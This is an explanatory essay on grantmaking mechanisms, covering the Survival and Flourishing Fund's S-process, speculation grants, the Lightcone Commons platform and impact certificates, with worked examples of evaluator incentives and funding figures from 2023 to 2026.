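The S-process's recommendations do not bind the donor. Before the end of that 2023 round, Tallinn gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on his own initiative. The S-process recommended $223,000. Tallinn also publishes his priorities. Liron Shapira, an evaluator in the 2026 round, told potential applicants in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (2026) that what gets funded all comes down to those priorities, with the risk of extinction from AI at the top. The evaluators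 are therefore much less independent about goals than about projects.

### What the design rewards

The curves require evaluators to decide how much money each project should get, which scores out of ten would leave open. They also discourage exaggeration, because if Asha overstates how much the policy group can use, the extra money comes out of what she could have given to the theory project.

The curves also continue past the point where the money ran out, so they contain recommendations for later donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists these recommendations from the 2025 round.

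One enthusiastic evaluator is enough to get a project funded. The theory project received $20,000 even though Ben thinks it worthless, because his zero rating affects only the money he allocates. If the donor had averaged the two sets of curves instead, all of the first $60,000 would have gone to the policy group. SFF says it favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable. In 2025 it recommended $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio, although at least two evaluators publicly disowned the recommendation.

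This is a sensible rule for hits-based giving, since the best projects may look strange to most people. But estimates of a project's value contain a lot of error, and the highest of several estimates is more likely than the others to be too high. Both the S-process and regranting will therefore fund some projects because one person overrated them. In the S-process, that person at least hears colleagues' objections before the money goes out.

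The design is weaker when everybody likes a project. Suppose Asha enters 8 as her starting value for the policy group, instead of her true 10. The group still gets $60,000, but Ben now pays $40,000 of it instead of $20,000. The theory project gets $40,000, and Ben's favourite, the training course, drops to $20,000. Asha's total value from all the grants, measured by her true curves, rises from 545 to 625 (in points times thousands of dollars), while Ben's falls from 520 to 460.

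If Ben also takes two points off his starting value, each of the three projects gets $40,000. Both evaluators now think the policy group is the best of the three and underfunded. Both are also worse off than if they had been honest, with 525 for Asha and 440 for Ben.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has been an SFF evaluator four times, doesn't think this is a serious problem. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Zvi, 2026), he says people can game the system somewhat, but not without being obvious. He also says SFF has been unusually good at getting everyone to play fair and shutting out those who don't.

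That is probably true of large distortions, because an evaluator who praises a group in a meeting and then gives it a low number will have to explain the difference. But a difference between 8 and 10 looks like ordinary disagreement, and Asha gained more from it than she would have from a larger distortion. Entering 4 would have given her only 565. She needed a good idea of Ben's curves to know that he would cover the cost. The discussions that make the grants better informed also give evaluators that knowledge.

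### Tracks, averages and matching pledges in 2025

In 2025 SFF divided its twelve evaluators into three tracks. Six worked in the Main Track, three in a Freedom Track concerned with concentrations of power, and three in a Fairness Track concerned with using AI to help people with little power. Applicants could flag their project for a specialised track, but evaluators in every track could fund any eligible application. Almost all applicants became eligible by receiving a speculation grant, a quick advance from one person.

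The total came to $34.33 million, well above the estimate of $10 million to $20 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

| Recommended by | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track, 6 evaluators | $6M–$12M | $14.97M |
| Freedom Track, 3 evaluators | $2M–$4M | $13.99M |
| Fairness Track, 3 evaluators | $2M–$4M | $1.80M |
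| Synthetic Mean Recommender | – | $3.58M |

The tracks affected who chose the projects more than what the projects were about. The Freedom Track's three evaluators directed $13.99 million, but applications that targeted freedom alone received $1.11 million from all evaluators. More than half of the total, $18.91 million, went to applications that targeted neither freedom nor fairness.

The Synthetic Mean Recommender is a simulated thirteenth evaluator whose curves are the average of the other evaluators' curves. Unlike turn-taking, averaging is sensitive to the size of the numbers evaluators enter, so SFF weights the average to give each evaluator equal influence.

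The simulated evaluator can fund projects that several evaluators rate well but none ranks first. It supplied $676,000 of the $919,000 for FAR AI, a research organisation that received modest amounts from the three tracks. It gave nothing to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which got $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track and only $46,000 from the Main Track. The simulated evaluator also gives some money to popular projects that each human evaluator might leave to the others. Because it distributes only about a tenth of the total, it reduces but does not reverse the S-process's preference for projects that individual evaluators are enthusiastic about.

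SFF also introduced matching pledges that year, in which Tallinn promises to give a project up to a certain amount if it raises money from other people by a deadline. The applicant chooses the matching rate. At a rate of 2x, Tallinn gives two dollars for every dollar the project raises from others, so a project with a $100,000 pledge has to raise $50,000 to receive all of it.

The final list had 29 of these pledges, worth $8.83 million. Most used a rate of 1x. MIRI, for instance, had to raise $1,392,000 to claim the same amount from Tallinn. FAR AI chose 0.25x, so it had to raise about $2.9 million to claim $719,000. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose 3x and had to raise $90,000 to claim $270,000.

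Applicants had a reason to take on this risk, because the algorithm raised their evaluations to reflect the good the outside money would do. If it counted outside money in full, each dollar from Tallinn would bring the project five dollars in total at a rate of 0.25x, compared with two at 1x. An organisation with reliable donors could therefore pick a low rate, look more cost-effective, and meet its target with gifts it would have received anyway.

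SFF hoped the pledges would encourage other donors and make organisations less dependent on it. Some may have, since telling hesitant donors that their gifts will be doubled is a strong argument if it's true. But the extra credit in the algorithm is justified only to the extent that the pledge brings in new money. A group could fulfil a pledge with money it would have raised anyway, so measuring the pledge's effect requires comparing the amount raised with what the group could have raised without it.

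### Totals since 2019 and the strain of 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) totals have grown quickly. The figures in the table combine SFF's rounds for each year, including specialised rounds and their advances. The figures up to 2024 come from SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The 2023 total includes $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants.

| Year | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
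| 2019 (last quarter) | $1M–$2M | $2.0M |
| 2020 | $3.3M–$4.5M | $5.4M |
| 2021 | $17M–$22M | $19.4M |
| 2022 | $13M–$18M | $18.1M |
| 2023 | $19M–$31M | $42.3M |
| 2024 | $6M–$19M | $24.0M |
| 2025 | $10M–$20M | $34.9M |
| 2026 (main round only) | $14M–$28M | $63.1M |

Results have never fallen below the estimate and have usually exceeded it. One possible reason is that donors find it hard to stop giving when they can see what another million dollars would fund. SFF may also be cautious about what it promises. In 2026 the main reason was that Moskovitz had joined as a second donor, although Tallinn's contribution alone would have exceeded the estimate. Shapira describes Tallinn as one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, so he may also have had much more to give.

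The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round of 2026 was more than 40% as large as all its earlier rounds combined. The fund also planned three rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, each with its own evaluators and $2 million to $4 million. It expected to announce their results by the end of November.

The evaluators' time has not grown with the money. Zvi reports that in 2026 they were supposed to spend 30 hours on more than 200 applications that had passed the initial filter. That is about nine minutes per application, before any meetings. He usually spends more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and still felt very short of time. He thought the opportunities were much better than before, but that the process was clearly breaking down under the number of applications. He partly blamed rules that made evaluators go through every application several times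 to little purpose.

Twelve evaluators working 30 hours each would have directed $63.1 million at about $175,000 an hour, compared with roughly $2,700 an hour for Coefficient Giving's AI staff in 2025. The S-process figure leaves out overtime, SFF's own staff and the people who make the advance grants, so the real gap is smaller. Even so, evaluators probably cannot investigate an unfamiliar organisation properly at this speed. They must be relying heavily on what they already knew about applicants, which favours organisations they have met or funded before.

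### How Lightcone Commons changes the process

Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, helped develop SFF's software before opening Lightcone Commons to other donors. Habryka (2026) writes in *Lightcone Commons* that anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year is welcome to join. Donors see the applications and nearly all the evaluations before committing money.

Evaluators and donors on the platform each enter a funding order. An evaluator might fund the policy group first, until the next dollar would do as much good at the theory project, then fund both until a third project is equally good. Donors can include evaluators as well as projects in their orders. Evaluators should make their orders much longer than their budgets seem to require, because other people will pay for part of what they recommend.

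When several people want to fund a project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Habryka gives an example in which one donor would fund a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

Suppose the first donor, Clara, has a budget of $3 million and the keener donor, Daniel, has $1 million. Clara pays $75,000 of the shared part and Daniel pays $25,000. Daniel then adds $50,000, so each pays $75,000 in total. If their budgets were swapped, Clara would pay $25,000 and Daniel $125,000.

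This appeals to smaller donors because a large donor pays most of the cost of anything they both like. But Clara, like Asha, is tempted to leave the project out of her order. If she does, Daniel will still bring its funding to $150,000, if he has enough money, and she can spend her $75,000 on something else. In that sense, her contribution would pay for whatever Daniel would otherwise have had to give up, without making the project any bigger.

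The platform makes such a move visible. Donors can simulate how they and others would divide each bill, and when one donor changes an allocation, all the others may respond. A round ends only when everyone has approved their final list. If donors keep changing their allocations in response to one another without settling, Habryka will arrange a compromise or remove a donor, though he thinks this is very unlikely. Donors then have two months to pay the grants they approved, and those who don't are barred from future rounds.

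Choosing evaluators takes a donor less time than choosing organisations to fund. Habryka recommends about ten hours for a donor who wants to pick evaluators by reading their work and watching their debates, and about 50 hours for one who wants to fund organisations directly. A donor who brings a trusted evaluator may need only two or three hours.

Evaluators receive 2 percent of the money they direct, and the platform charges another 3 percent. Donors pay both fees on top of their grants, with discounts for large donors. Habryka had seven confirmed evaluators for the first round, including himself and Zvi. If $20 million were divided equally among them, each would earn up to about $57,000 for a minimum of 60 to 80 hours' work.

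A fee of this size might get busy experts to take the job seriously, which a $400,000 regranting budget often failed to do. The fee doesn't favour one project over another, but it rewards evaluators for being popular with donors. An evaluator who tells rich newcomers that their favourite organisations are ineffective may earn less than anyone else on the platform, even though this may be the most useful work done there.

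Habryka also dropped several of SFF's requirements. Evaluators don't have to attend meetings, and they can ignore applications outside their field, as Zvi planned to do. There are no special tracks, and applicants no longer need an advance grant to be considered on equal terms. Individuals don't have to arrange a fiscal sponsor first, as SFF requires, because Lightcone will provide one if the work counts as charitable.

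Letting evaluators specialise should give them more time for the applications they read, but some applications may get no serious attention. At SFF, at least one evaluator investigates every application in the round. At Lightcone Commons, staff rate each application from one to five stars when it arrives, and an evaluator may never look beyond that rating. A commenter on the announcement asked whether these ratings would let the staff's own preferences influence where the money goes. They could, particularly for unknown applicants, who most need someone to read past the summary.

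The software gives matching pledges no special credit, so evaluators have to judge for themselves whether a pledge will bring in new money. One commenter, who had been through SFF with a matching pledge, welcomed this because much of the matching money would have arrived anyway. The commenter added that, under the old rules, a group might use a grant of Moskovitz's money from Coefficient Giving to unlock more of his money on the platform. Habryka does not expect many people to ask for pledges, but Tallinn, his largest donor, offered the platform itself $10 million on condition that others gave $10 million too. The other donors on Habryka's tentative list had indicated about $14 million.

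An SFF round takes six to eight months. Lightcone Commons planned a round every three months, with decisions two months after the deadline. When a commenter complained that some applicants might still wait five months, Habryka replied that later rounds would keep applications open for longer, and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027 and decide within two or three weeks. If he succeeds, evaluators will have much less time for discussion, which is a large part of what distinguishes the S-process from a group of regrantors with shared software.

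### The first round of Lightcone Commons

Applications for the first round closed on 23 August 2026, and recommendations were due about two months later. Lightcone Commons had decided the grants and posted a report on the round by mid-November.

Habryka had expected the round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Manifund's estimate of $45 million for the platform in 2026 suggests a much larger round, because the next one isn't due to finish until January. Some of the difference could be direct grants outside the round, although Habryka had said these would be limited at first.

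Donors have also started adding their own calls for applications. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* lets applicants seek money from a fund sponsored by Ought, which once received money through Future Fund regranting. Their applications also enter the standard round, so any other donor on the platform can share the cost.

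## How quick advance grants are repaid by a later round

A yearly round suits organisations that can plan a year ahead. The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed applications for its main 2026 round on 22 April, and expected to announce its recommendations in September and pay them by the end of December. A researcher whose salary runs out in June can't wait that long, and neither can a group that has just found the right person to hire.

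The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its quick advance grants speculation grants. A speculator approves each grant alone, and if the evaluators in the next round also like the project, SFF restores money to the speculator's budget. The programme began in 2022 with about 20 volunteer speculators and a combined budget of around $4 million, according to SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. By February 2025 it had about 40 speculators with about $20 million, all from Jaan Tallinn.

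### From application to repayment

In outline, the procedure in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* runs as follows:

1. The applicant fills in one form, which is both a request for a speculation grant and an application to the next round. There is no shorter form for people in a hurry.
2. A speculator who likes the project approves a grant. SFF expects speculators to tell one another what they have approved, but they don't need anyone's agreement.
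3. SFF arranges the payment and subtracts the amount from the speculator's budget. The budget is only an entry in a spreadsheet, so speculators never hold any money.
4. Months later, the evaluators decide how much the project should get in total. If they recommend more than the advance, the project receives the difference. If they recommend less, it keeps what it has.
5. SFF adds money to the speculator's budget according to how highly the evaluators valued the grant.

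A speculator can decide within a week, but most applicants wait between a few weeks and a month, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Charities then usually get the money in about 20 business days, although checks can add one to three months. Background checks on companies can take just as long. This is slower than Manifund's fastest grants but much faster than waiting for a full round.

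### An example with $10,000

Suppose a speculator called Elena has a budget of $100,000 and advances $10,000 to a research group. Under the simplest repayment rule, the first $10,000 that the later round allocates to the group goes back into Elena's budget.

| | Evaluators recommend $40,000 | Evaluators recommend nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Group receives after the round | $30,000 | $0 |
| Group receives in total | $40,000 | $10,000 |
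| Elena's budget after the round | $100,000 | $90,000 |

The group gets at least $10,000 whatever the evaluators decide, so it can start work before they meet. If they turn the group down, the donor has spent $10,000 on work the round would not have funded, and Elena has less to give next time.

If Elena always spends her whole budget and the evaluators always agree with her, she can give away the same $100,000 every round. If they agree with half of her grants each round, she has $50,000 for the second round and $25,000 for the third, and will never give away more than $200,000 in total.

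Repayment also removes the temptation to play "funding chicken", in which Manifund's regrantors wait for someone else to pay. If the evaluators are sure to fund a project, Elena will get her money back, so she has no reason to wait.

### SFF's own formula

SFF's rule can return more than the speculator spent. After the round, the software runs the evaluators' preferences again, counting the most valuable dollar granted in the round as $1 and every other dollar as a fraction of that. If the evaluators value the group's first $10,000 at an average of 60 cents per dollar, Elena's grant is worth $6,000.

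Tallinn then chooses a total amount, B, for replenishing all the speculators' budgets. If vᵢ is the value of grant i, the speculator who made it receives

vᵢ × B / (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ).

If B is three times the combined value of all the grants, Elena receives $18,000 and ends up with $108,000. She would have broken even if the evaluators had valued her grant at 33 cents per dollar. In SFF's own example, a speculator with $200,000 makes a $50,000 grant that the evaluators value at $33,000. With the same multiple, the speculator gets $99,000 back and ends up with $249,000.

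This makes speculators compete for B, since a higher value for one speculator's grant leaves less for the others. The programme as a whole grows only if Tallinn puts in more than the speculators spent.

The formula also favours small advances to popular organisations. Because evaluators place less value on each additional dollar an organisation receives, the first $10,000 for a favourite earns more credit per dollar than the first $200,000. A speculator who only wanted a bigger budget would therefore spread small grants among the organisations most likely to do well in the round. Many of these organisations could have waited for the round, and because SFF deducts the advance from their later grant, they receive the money a few months sooner but don't receive more in total.

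### What happened to the advances in 2025

In the table that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) published for its 2025 round, speculators' awards add up to $7.67 million across 82 of the 88 listed projects. Just over half of the projects were awarded $40,000 or less. SFF had already paid $6.74 million of the total when it announced the results. Most of the rest depended on recipients meeting the terms of a matching pledge, so some advances were no faster than the round itself.

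For seven projects, the advance was larger than the amount evaluators later recommended. The excess totaled $0.59 million, about 8 percent of the money advanced. The table below shows three of these projects and two whose recommendations were far larger than their advances.

| Project | Advance | Evaluators' recommendation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Project | $520,000 | $383,000 | –$137,000 |
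| Center for AI Safety | $434,000 | $289,000 | –$145,000 |
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | $235,000 | $85,000 | –$150,000 |
| SecureDNA | $80,000 | $1,500,000 | +$1,420,000 |
| PIBBSS | $20,000 | $1,014,000 | +$994,000 |

The evaluators didn't reject any of the first three. They recommended $383,000 for the Secure AI Project, more than most projects received. The result for the Center for AI Safety also depends on whether its sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, is included. The Action Fund had an advance of $285,000 and a recommendation of $772,000, so together the two received about $342,000 more from the evaluators than from the speculators.

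The small advances to SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, and PIBBSS, a research organisation, were not bad predictions. A speculator with a typical budget of $400,000 could not have advanced $1.5 million. For PIBBSS, all of the remaining $994,000 was a matching pledge, so the $20,000 was the only money it could get from SFF without first raising funds elsewhere.

The 8 percent figure may overstate how well the speculators predicted the evaluators' recommendations. The seven projects account for the whole $0.59 million excess, so it doesn't include advances to applicants for whom the evaluators recommended nothing, the cases in which a speculator's prediction failed completely. If 60 such applicants had received $10,000 each, the smallest common advance in the table, the true excess would be about twice as large. The table also doesn't show which speculator made each advance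 or how much SFF returned to that speculator's budget, so outsiders can't use it to find the best speculators.

The second half of 2023 looks much worse. The amounts that the Survival and Flourishing Fund published for that round add up to about $3.7 million in advances from speculators to twelve organisations, of which about $1.73 million, or 47 percent, exceeded the later recommendations. This doesn't necessarily mean that the evaluators disagreed with the speculators. They evidently liked the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy organisation, but most of the money they recommended for it was from the round's other donor, the Future of Life Institute. The Centre had an advance of $577,000, and the later recommendations were $60,000 from Tallinn's SFF money and $769,000 from the Institute.

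SFF's formula removes other donors from the simulation before it values a speculation grant, so a speculator can gain from a grant that looks far too large in the published table.

### The advance as an entry ticket

In 2023 SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received a recommendation of $548,000 without an advance. By 2025 applicants needed an advance, called a speculation grant, to be sure that the evaluators would consider them. SecureBio got one for $20,000 that year, followed by a recommendation of $754,000. The guaranteed consideration probably mattered more than the $20,000.

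The same rule applied in 2026. Speculators had until 6 May, two weeks after the main round's deadline, to admit an applicant. Evaluators could also add an application themselves, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund says this is rare. Six of the 88 projects in the 2025 table had no speculation grant, including the Civic AI Security Program, which still received $600,000.

SFF reports that over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant. The share is high mainly because few applications could enter any other way, so it doesn't show an applicant's chance of getting a speculation grant. That chance would be the number of grants divided by the number of requests. For 2026, there is only a rough figure for the number of grants, based on Zvi Mowshowitz's report that more than 200 applications passed the filter.

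The filter saves time because evaluators are only required to skim applications that have a speculation grant. It is also fairly easy to pass, since an applicant needs to convince only one of about 40 speculators, and a $10,000 grant uses 2.5 percent of a typical speculator's budget. But if no speculator takes an interest, the evaluators may never look at the application closely. SFF gives no feedback to applicants without a recommendation, so they can't tell whether the speculators rejected their application or never read it in full.

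The grant's two purposes also conflict. An entry filter should let in strange projects that one evaluator might love, because the S-process is designed to fund them, but most of these projects will get nothing, so a speculator who wants to protect a budget should avoid them. SFF tells speculators to keep approving whatever they find valuable and not to let the entry rule change their approach much.

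### Lightspeed Grants and direct grantors

In 2023, Habryka's Lightcone Infrastructure tried to speed up the round itself. Through Lightspeed Grants, it planned to give away $5 million and answer applicants within 60 days, or 14 if they needed a fast decision. The urgent grants came from SFF's speculators, who could spend their existing budgets on Lightspeed's applicants.

When Habryka designed Lightcone Commons, he kept the fast grants but dropped SFF's requirement that applicants have one before entering a round. He listed that requirement among the parts of SFF's process he was dissatisfied with. When a commenter pointed out that SFF's evaluators could make exceptions, he replied that he still wouldn't feel comfortable telling applicants that a speculation grant was optional in any meaningful sense. Lightcone Commons also has less need for a filter, because its evaluators don't have to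 look at every application.

Direct grantors make the platform's fast grants. Any donor can invite one, give them a budget, and choose whether to review each grant personally, have Lightcone's staff do a simple check, or let the money go out at once. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka describes these grants partly as insurance for projects that might get nothing in the next round. He expected few of them in the first round, but eventually wants most successful applicants to have some money within one or two weeks of applying.

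Repayment works as in the $10,000 example. By default, a direct grantor can get back the whole advance but no more, so even someone whose choices are endorsed in the round 90 percent of the time will slowly run out of money. A grantor's budget grows only if donors add to it. Habryka encourages donors to give more to grantors who made outstanding grants, and to repay part of the advance when a project narrowly misses out. Partial repayment makes it less risky to fund an unusual project, but it also makes a grantor's future budget depend more on staying in favour with a particular donor.

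### Predicting the evaluators or predicting results

Both systems determine a speculator's return when the round ends, which is usually too early to know whether the project worked. They measure how closely the speculator agreed with the evaluators, which is a good substitute for measuring results only to the extent that the evaluators are right.

Suppose half of all projects are good, and the evaluators fund 70 percent of the good ones and 30 percent of the bad ones. Three speculators each start with $100,000, make many small grants and spend everything before each round. One of them can always recognise a good project. Another knows nothing about the projects but always knows what the evaluators will fund. The third chooses at random. With simple repayment, they would do about this well:

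| Speculator | Grants to good projects | Money repaid | Budget after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge of projects | 100% | 70% | $34,300 |
| Perfect predictor of evaluators | 70% | 100% | $100,000 |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% | $12,500 |

The rule rewards good judgement, since the perfect judge ends up with far more than the person who guesses. But the person who can predict the evaluators ends up with almost three times as much as the perfect judge, despite giving 30 percent of the money to bad projects. SFF's formula would produce the same ratio, because Tallinn's choice of B scales everyone's repayment by the same factor.

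A speculator's results also depend on who the evaluators are. In 2025, $1,002,000 of PIBBSS's recommendation came from the Freedom Track and only $12,000 from the Main Track. If the Freedom Track had had three different evaluators, PIBBSS's speculator might have looked like a poor judge of the same project. SFF brings in new evaluators every year, which makes it harder to tailor grants to their tastes but also adds a good deal of luck to the results.

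Some speculators have an advantage in predicting the evaluators because they are evaluators themselves. Of the nine people SFF named as evaluators in 2025, five were also on its list of speculators that February. SFF removes a speculator's own numbers before valuing their grants, so they can't repay themselves directly. But they can still argue for the project in meetings, and any colleagues they persuade will raise the value of the grant.

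Repaying advance grants later, based on the projects' results, would reward a grantmaker who judged projects perfectly, but their budget would take years to replenish. The Survival and Flourishing Fund would first have to find out what became of the projects, and it says that it generally does not track grantees after a grant.

Speculators can also ignore the incentive, since a larger budget brings them no income. SFF explicitly allows them to spend money on projects that the evaluators are unlikely to value, and some early speculators seem to have done so. The first grants included $190,000 for eight education programmes, mostly in mathematics and science. One of these, a maths circle in Eugene, Oregon, received $30,000.

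## How impact certificates are meant to work

A speculator's budget is replenished when evaluators like a project, usually long before anyone knows whether it worked. Impact certificates, which are shares in a project's future prize money, delay the reward until there are results, and they let anyone with money act as a speculator.

### Where the idea came from

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed the original version, called "certificates of impact", in the mid-2010s. Anyone who did something good could declare that they owned a certificate for it and then sell it. Donors who joined the system would treat owning the certificate as equivalent to having done the deed. If they would spend $100 to make something happen, they would also pay $100 to someone who had already made it happen. The certificate had to come from the people who did the work, and each deed could have only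 one.

The developer of a malaria vaccine could raise money from investors, give them the impact certificate if the vaccine worked, and let them sell it to a donor who cares about malaria. Grantmakers and prize-givers would both be buying certificates, grantmakers before the work is done and prize-givers afterwards. Christiano and Grace (2015) argued for this system in *Why certificates?*, published on the website of the Impact Purchase, their own attempt to start buying certificates.

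Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, came to a similar idea through the problem of how to pay for free software. In July 2021 he and Optimism, a company that builds on Ethereum, proposed "retroactive public goods funding". He reasoned that people agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be useful. Matuschak's *Retroactive public goods funding* describes two versions. In both, a body called the Results Oracle commits to rewarding projects that have delivered value. It can pay a list of projects chosen by experts, or it can pay through a token for each project, which gives people a reason to buy the tokens of promising projects early. Optimism began with direct payments. According to P2P Foundation's *Optimism*, 24 voters decided its first round.

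Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wanted to use certificates for his own grant programme. In July 2022, his *Impact Markets* went through the practical choices. If a charity needs $1 million to build and stock a medicine factory but sells only $400,000 of shares, it can't build the factory and the investors have wasted their money, so cautious investors won't go first. Alexander's solution was an assurance contract, as on Kickstarter, in which investors pay only if their pledges add up to the full amount.

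He also noticed that ambitious founders could scare off investors. Suppose the charity can cure malaria in Senegal for $1 million, and wants another $9 million to try the same in the rest of West Africa. One investor correctly predicts that the Senegal work will produce $5 million of benefit and the expansion nothing. If one certificate covers both, that investor pays $1 million for a tenth of it and gets back $500,000. Selling a separate certificate for the expansion avoids this.

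Alexander was less sure what the buyer of a certificate owns. He wrote that the traditional answer is all the credit for the deed, but some credit can't be transferred. If a biologist cures malaria and sells the certificate, Harvard won't offer the buyer a professorship. Alexander also expected people to be angry if a billionaire bought the credit for a water pump that a Kenyan teenager had built. One answer is to sell only the credit for funding the work. Investors don't need to settle the question, as long as everyone agrees who gets the prize money.

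### From a proposal to a payout

On the site that Manifund built, a founder posts a proposal with a minimum amount of money, and investors bid for shares in an auction that typically lasts a week or two. Each bid states an amount and a valuation, which is what the whole project would cost at that price per share. The software accepts bids from the highest valuation down until it has sold all the shares, and everyone pays the price of the lowest successful bid. Manifund's *Impact certificates* gives this example, in which the founder needs at least $5,000:

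| Bid | Valuation offered | Share received at the final $6,000 valuation |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10,000 | one sixth |
| $3,000 | $8,000 | one half |
| $2,000 | $6,000 | one third |
| $3,000 | $5,000 | none |

The founder gets $6,000. If the bids had exceeded the $5,000 minimum without using up all the shares, the project would have gone ahead and the unsold shares would have stayed on sale at the same valuation. If the bids had fallen short of the minimum, nobody would have paid anything. Founders can also keep some shares to sell later or to give to people who help.

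Investors can trade their shares while the work goes on. When it ends, retroactive funders read the founders' reports, decide what each project was worth and offer to buy the shares at that valuation. Investors can accept or refuse. If a foundation values the project in the table at $18,000, the investor who bought half of it for $3,000 can sell that half for $9,000, a profit of $6,000.

For legal reasons, however, Manifund lets people use their profits only for donations to charity. Alexander's lawyer had told him that certificates are unregistered securities, which Americans can legally sell to accredited investors (roughly, people who earn more than $200,000 a year). Manifund also admits only accredited investors. Under the charity rule, successful investors get more money to direct next time but no income, like speculators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The rule therefore keeps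 out the profit-seeking firms that Alexander eventually hoped to attract.

### When a share is worth its price

An investor who ignores interest and can afford to lose the money should buy a share if

p × V × s > C.

Here p is the probability that the project earns a prize, V is the average prize for the whole project if it does, s is the fraction of the certificate on offer, and C is the price of that fraction.

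Suppose Farah thinks that a study of laboratory accidents has a 25 percent chance of earning a prize, and that the prize would average $100,000. A 40 percent share of the prize is worth 0.25 × $100,000 × 0.4 = $10,000 to her, so she should buy it at $8,000 and refuse at $12,000. If the study costs $12,000 and Farah is the only investor, the founder has to sell her more than 48 percent.

Even at $8,000, Farah loses everything three times out of four. If she bought ten such shares in unrelated projects, the chance of losing everything would fall to about 6 percent, but few people have the time to find ten good ones. Alexander thought nobody should buy certificates with money they don't want to lose.

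V is the amount a funder will pay, which may have little to do with how much good the project does. Farah therefore has to predict both whether the project will succeed and what the funder will value, just as speculators have to predict evaluators' judgments. A funder can make this easier by publishing what it would have paid for a list of past projects, as one of Alexander's reviewers suggested.

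V can also depend on other investors. If a funder sets aside $1 million in prizes and investors buy $1 million of certificates, the investors break even on average. If others then buy another $9 million, the average investor gets back ten cents on the dollar. Limiting sales to the size of the prize fund prevents this, but if every project turns out to be excellent, some will get less than they deserve. Alexander preferred a funder so much larger than the market that it could reward every project that was good enough.

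### What the funder hopes to gain

Retroactive funders leave forecasting to investors and only have to recognise whether a project succeeded. Alexander gives the example that it is obvious now that penicillin worked and flying cars didn't.

Suppose there are many malaria charities that each need $1 million. A quarter of them will produce $5 million of benefit and the rest will produce nothing. A funder who can't tell them apart spends $4 million on grants for each success. An investor who picks winners half the time spends $2 million per success. Any price between $2 million and $4 million for a successful charity's certificate leaves both better off.

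The gain in this example comes entirely from the investor picking projects better than the funder does. If the investor also picks winners only a quarter of the time, each success costs $4 million and there is no gain to share. The funder still pays for failures indirectly, because investors who expect to lose money on most projects will demand more for the successful ones. But when the forecasts are bad, the investor takes the loss instead of the funder.

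The funder may also save time. If one conference in five meets its standard and assessing a plan takes a day, it spends five days assessing plans for each good conference it finds. If it waits until the conferences are over, the organisers of the other four may never apply for a prize, and it spends one day. But investors then have to assess the plans instead, and a busy expert's time is just as valuable when a different organisation uses it.

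Optimism's experience is the largest test of whether people find it easier to judge the past. *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding*, by a data analyst who worked with Optimism, reviews its second to fifth rounds. In the third, voters had to divide tokens among more than 600 projects and felt overwhelmed, and borderline projects campaigned for the 17 votes they needed. In the fourth, voters chose between measures of success instead of projects, which they found much easier, but the measures missed things like quality. In the fifth, voters assessed 20 to 30 projects each, in groups sorted by expertise. Experts and non-experts chose quite differently, and most voters who saw both results preferred the experts'.

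The analyst concluded that people are good at judging which of two projects was more valuable but bad at judging by how much. This is a serious problem for certificates, because investors need a price. In the fifth round, small projects tended to get 1 or 2 percent of the money and large ones only 3 to 5 percent, so a large project could probably have earned more by splitting into five. The analyst also said there was still no data showing that retroactive funding produced better outcomes. These findings don't refute Buterin's principle, since choosing in advance might have gone even worse, but the value of most projects is harder to recognise than that of penicillin.

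### Who keeps the surplus

Suppose a funder has $5 million, and everyone can see that a $1 million project will produce $5 million of benefit. Funding the project conventionally would leave $4 million for other projects, while paying its full value retroactively would use the whole budget. If five such projects were available, the same $5 million could have funded all of them and produced $25 million of benefit.

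When a funder pays more for a certificate than the work cost, investors or founders get the difference. If founders sell shares at cost, the first buyer can get a share for $100 and resell it for $499. If founders auction the shares or keep some for themselves, the founders get rich. Alexander mentions an AI safety researcher on an ordinary six-figure salary whose work large foundations might value at $10 million a year. If certificates worked perfectly, the foundations could end up paying more than ten times as much for the same research.

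Christiano recognized that certificate buyers might pay for work that would have happened anyway, and thought this problem would be worst for the first donors to join. In his example, physicists who would do some cosmology anyway could sell the certificates to cosmology donors, whose money would then have no counterfactual impact. He replied, acknowledging that he was guessing, that many cheap ways to do good go unused because nobody rewards them, and that getting people to use them matters more than who receives the money.

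The simplest remedy is for funders to pay less than the full value. In the malaria example, $3 million is enough to reward the skilled investor. But funders can't set the right discount without estimating investors' costs and failures. A commenter on Manifund's scheme suggested paying a project's cost divided by its original chance of success, then withdrew the idea. Under that rule, a $1 million project with a 25 percent chance would earn $4 million if it succeeded, and one with a 10 percent chance would earn $10 million. Investors would break even on average on both, so they would have no reason to prefer the better one. The funder would also have to estimate the original chances, which the scheme is meant to leave to investors.

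Alexander tried having investors compete by asking for a smaller share of the certificate. If one investor offered $1 million for 25 percent and another offered the same amount for 21 percent, the second would win, and would receive $1.05 million if the certificate were valued at $5 million. The founder would keep the other 79 percent but couldn't sell it. Alexander called this a hack, partly because founders have little reason to care how much of an unsellable share they keep.

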